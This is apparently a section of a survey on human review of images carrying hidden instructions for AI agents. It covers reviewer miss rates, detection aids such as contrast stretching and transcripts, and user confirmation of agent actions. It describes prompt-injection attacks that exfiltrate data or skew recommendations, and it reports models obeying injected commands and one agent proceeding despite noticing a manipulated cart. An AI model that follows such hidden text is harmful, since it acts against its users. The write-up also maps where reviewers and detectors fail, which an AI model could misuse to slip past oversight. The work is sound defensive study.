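Hidden instructions are presumably rare in most collections of images, which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in laboratory searches that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. A person who has looked through hundreds of images without finding anything tends to stop searching sooner and becomes more willing to say that nothing is there.

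People also miss obvious things while concentrating on something else. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many viewers who were counting basketball passes didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Someone looking for the cheapest jacket in a screenshot may likewise miss small print at the edge of the page, because reading it doesn't help them compare prices.

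These findings probably apply to hidden text, but we can't use the miss rates to predict how often a reviewer would fail. The people in Wolfe's experiments knew what they were looking for, whereas an image reviewer may not know what form the hidden text will take, which would make the job harder. But printed words attract attention, so legible text might be easier to notice than an arbitrary object. If the letters are too faint for the eye to detect, the reviewer would miss them no matter how often they appeared.

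People can also overlook defects when they check an AI agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were asked to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the other defects, even when they were highly confident.

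In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they checked a system closely at first and then let it work once it seemed reliable. That is reasonable for most tasks, but a reviewer who does this may be paying the least attention when the first hidden instruction arrives. A reviewer's confidence is also poor evidence that an image contains no hidden text.

One remedy is to add test images with harmless hidden text to the reviewers' queue. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Reviewers then encounter hidden text more often, and the organisation can measure how often they catch it, though only for the kinds of hidden text it thought to include.

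### What a 70% catch rate would mean

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 images, 10 of which contain hidden text, and has a 70% chance of catching each of those 10. On average, the reviewer would miss 3. If each catch is independent, the chance of catching all 10 is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so an attacker who needs only one image to get through would almost certainly succeed.

The reviewer will also flag some clean images by mistake. The share of flagged images that really contain hidden text is

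P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of images with hidden text, d is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.1%, d = 70% and f = 1%, P is about 6.5%. The reviewer flags 107 images, of which 100 are clean.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness, because a reviewer who approves every image without looking is right 99.9% of the time. Even a careful audit of these 10,000 images would give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate, since only 10 of them contain hidden text. A reviewer who catches 7 of the 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

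Adding a second reviewer would raise the catch rate to 91% if the two made independent mistakes. But they would probably miss many of the same images, since text too faint for one person is likely to be too faint for another.

Checking images by eye also takes a long time. At 10 seconds per image, 10,000 images take almost 28 hours. If each image is 8,000 by 6,000 pixels and the reviewer inspects it at full size in 25 sections, spending 10 seconds on each, the job takes nearly 700 hours.

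### Zooming, contrast stretching and transcripts

Tools can make some hidden text easier to find, but each works on a different kind. The table shows what each tool should reveal, based on how it works. Nobody has measured how much these tools help human reviewers find hidden instructions.

| Aid | What it reveals | Likely false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooming in | Tiny text with enough contrast | Few | Faint text, and areas the reviewer skips |
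| Contrast stretching | Faint text on an even background | Compression marks, noise, paper texture | Text lost in a busy background |
| Transcript by a separate model | Words that model can read | Labels, signs and other ordinary text | Words that model can't read, and pictures that mislead without words |

Zooming in can also make some hidden text harder to see. Large, soft letters hidden in a scene are easier to recognise when the picture is small, so a thorough inspection needs both an enlarged and a reduced view.

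Contrast stretching spreads a narrow range of brightness over the full scale:

v′ = 255 × (v − a) / (b − a)

Here v is the original colour value, and a and b are the ends of the range to stretch. With a = 245 and b = 255, off-white letters at 250 become mid-grey at about 128, while the white background stays at 255. The contrast ratio rises from 1.04:1 to about 4:1, which makes the letters obvious if they are big enough.

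Stretching a picture's contrast from its darkest pixel to its lightest does nothing if the picture already contains both black and white. Near-black letters need a narrower range, such as 0 to 10. Stretching red, green and blue separately could also expose text that differs from its background mainly in colour, like the pale blue words on yellow in Brave's demonstration. On gravel or foliage, stretching amplifies the background along with the letters, so the text may remain hidden.

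A test of the automated detector *SnapGuard* gives some idea of how well image processing works, although it did not involve human reviewers. SnapGuard brings out pale text by inverting pixels brighter than 240, and measures how much edge sharpness varies across the image. It caught an average of 66% of attacks across eight types, with false alarms on 9% of clean images. Without the inversion, it caught 57% and raised false alarms on 8%.

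Inversion leaves off-white at 250 still only 5 units from white, because white becomes 0 and the off-white becomes 5. Grey letters at 233 stay at 233 while the white around them turns black, so they stand out sharply. Inversion is therefore likely to help more with pale grey text than with the faintest off-white.

On the 10,000 images in the example, a detector with these rates would catch 6 or 7 of the 10 with hidden text and flag about 900 clean ones. If a person then reviewed only the flagged images and recognised 70% of the real cases among them, together they would catch 4 or 5, fewer than the person alone. The detector would help more if it displayed the words it found, since the reviewer would no longer have to find them.

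A transcript does this for every image, but many of the words will be harmless. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) cites an estimate that half the images in LAION2B, a large collection used to train models, contain text. If the example's images were similar, a rule that flagged any text would flag about 5,000 of the 10,000. A person or program would still have to decide which words didn't belong.

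Automated tools are poor at catching hidden text. *SnapGuard* compared five existing detectors that analysed only the extracted text, and they caught between 0% and 29% of attacks. Some attacks misled the agent with altered pixels and contained no words, so these rates may understate how well a detector would catch written instructions. Extracting the text took about 79 seconds per screenshot with the recognition model used.

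The transcribing model can follow the instruction it is asked to transcribe, as Qwen3-VL-8B did when Liu and colleagues asked it to copy typed replacement commands. Traditional text-recognition software avoids that risk because it can't follow instructions, but it may read faint or distorted letters less well. With either tool, the transcript should go to the reviewer and not to the agent, since models often obey typed commands more readily than commands in images.

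### Whether a model can predict what people overlook

If a model could predict what a person would miss, developers could use it to screen images for text that an agent can read but its user can't. Chen found that one method, giving the model a persona (a description of the viewer it should imitate), doesn't work for imitating eyesight.

In the reading test, the models mostly copied the acuity stated in the persona. Gemini-3.8-Flash stopped reading within one chart line of that acuity for 50 of the 56 people with low vision. The persona also gave each person's contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. A simple statistical formula that used these along with acuity could predict, to some extent, who would read worse than their acuity suggested, but the models made no detectable use of them.

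Chen then compared describing poor eyesight with changing the picture itself. Four people with normal vision had named objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. Fourteen models received either the blurred photographs or the sharp originals with a description of equally poor eyesight. Chen compared the resulting losses in accuracy with

R = Δ_model / Δ_people

where each Δ is the total loss in accuracy over all the blur levels. A value of 1 means that the model lost as much accuracy as the people did, and 0 means that it lost none.

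Telling the models to imagine blurred eyesight had no meaningful effect on any of the 14. At the strongest blur, people were only guessing, while models told to imagine seeing that poorly still named 84% to 98% of the objects. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered every model's accuracy, and in seven models, including Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, accuracy fell about as much as it did in people.

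Models did better when asked to estimate how well people would do than when asked to imitate them. When Chen asked for people's accuracy at each level of vision loss, the three leading models estimated 80% to 98% of the real loss. For individual photographs, they estimated only 42% to 74%. A security check requires estimates for individual images, because it must determine whether people will miss the text in a particular image.

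Chen didn't test hidden text, and the blur test measured recognition when people were paying attention. A developer could blur or shrink an image to match a user's screen and eyesight, then check whether a model can still read the text. That would help identify text too small for the user to read, but not legible text that the user overlooks while busy with something else. Nobody has shown that a model can predict what a user will overlook.

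### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or placing an order. The user can then stop an attack without finding the hidden text, but has to judge the proposed action without knowing what caused it.

Confirmation works best when the action is clearly unrelated to the request, like the email to a stranger in the calendar attack. If the user asked the agent to reply to several emails, one extra reply may look normal. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more likely to attempt an attacker's task when it resembled the user's. Users may therefore find it hardest to recognise the attacks that agents are most likely to attempt.

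*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some evidence about how people supervise a web agent. The study used 16 imitation websites, each designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a preselected option or a misleading question. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping it.

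On the site that disguised relevant information, people avoided the trap in 33% of cases when supervising and 20% when working alone. These figures appear to be 4 of 12 people and 2 of 10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Operator had paused at this task to ask the user for confirmation when the researchers tested it by itself. A pause gives people a chance to object, but they may not know what to look for.

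The paper reports that supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. Operator avoided many of the traps by itself, so some of the improvement came from the agent rather than the people watching it.

Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices, and their attention narrowed to the path it was taking through the site. This makes hidden text easy to miss, because it may be in a part of the page unrelated to the agent's next click. Participants were watching recordings, so their decisions had no real consequences, and people may become less careful after approving hundreds of ordinary requests.

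Users may rely on a sign of success instead of checking the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Someone approving a web agent's actions might likewise treat a familiar website name as proof that a link is safe. In the Comet attack, the stolen email address was part of the link, so a confirmation request would have to show the full link and point out that it contained personal data.

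Asking the user to confirm actions also doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. If hidden text makes a model recommend a weak job candidate or describe a tumour as healthy tissue, the user has no action to refuse.

### What people catch well

Human review is still worthwhile against crude attacks. Participants in the *MIRAGE* study nearly always picked out instructions written plainly on a page, although the comparison made this easier. A reviewer who sees many images may also become suspicious if the same odd wording recurs, but an attacker can avoid this by varying the text.

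People are also good at noticing when a result differs from what they wanted. In the study of manipulative websites, one site secretly added an extra item to the shopping cart, and 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7, running as a web agent, recorded the duplicate item in its reasoning but went to the checkout anyway. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues found faults easily once something visibly failed.

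Reviewers can therefore detect an instruction they can't see by comparing the model's answer with the original request. For example, GPT-4V mentioned a cosmetics sale when shown a square that looked blank, which was a reason to inspect the picture. This check only works if the attacker wants something the user would find strange.

People can also catch some text that models can't read, such as large, soft letters in a scene. Human reports of banned messages are therefore still useful, even where automated checks are better at finding small text.
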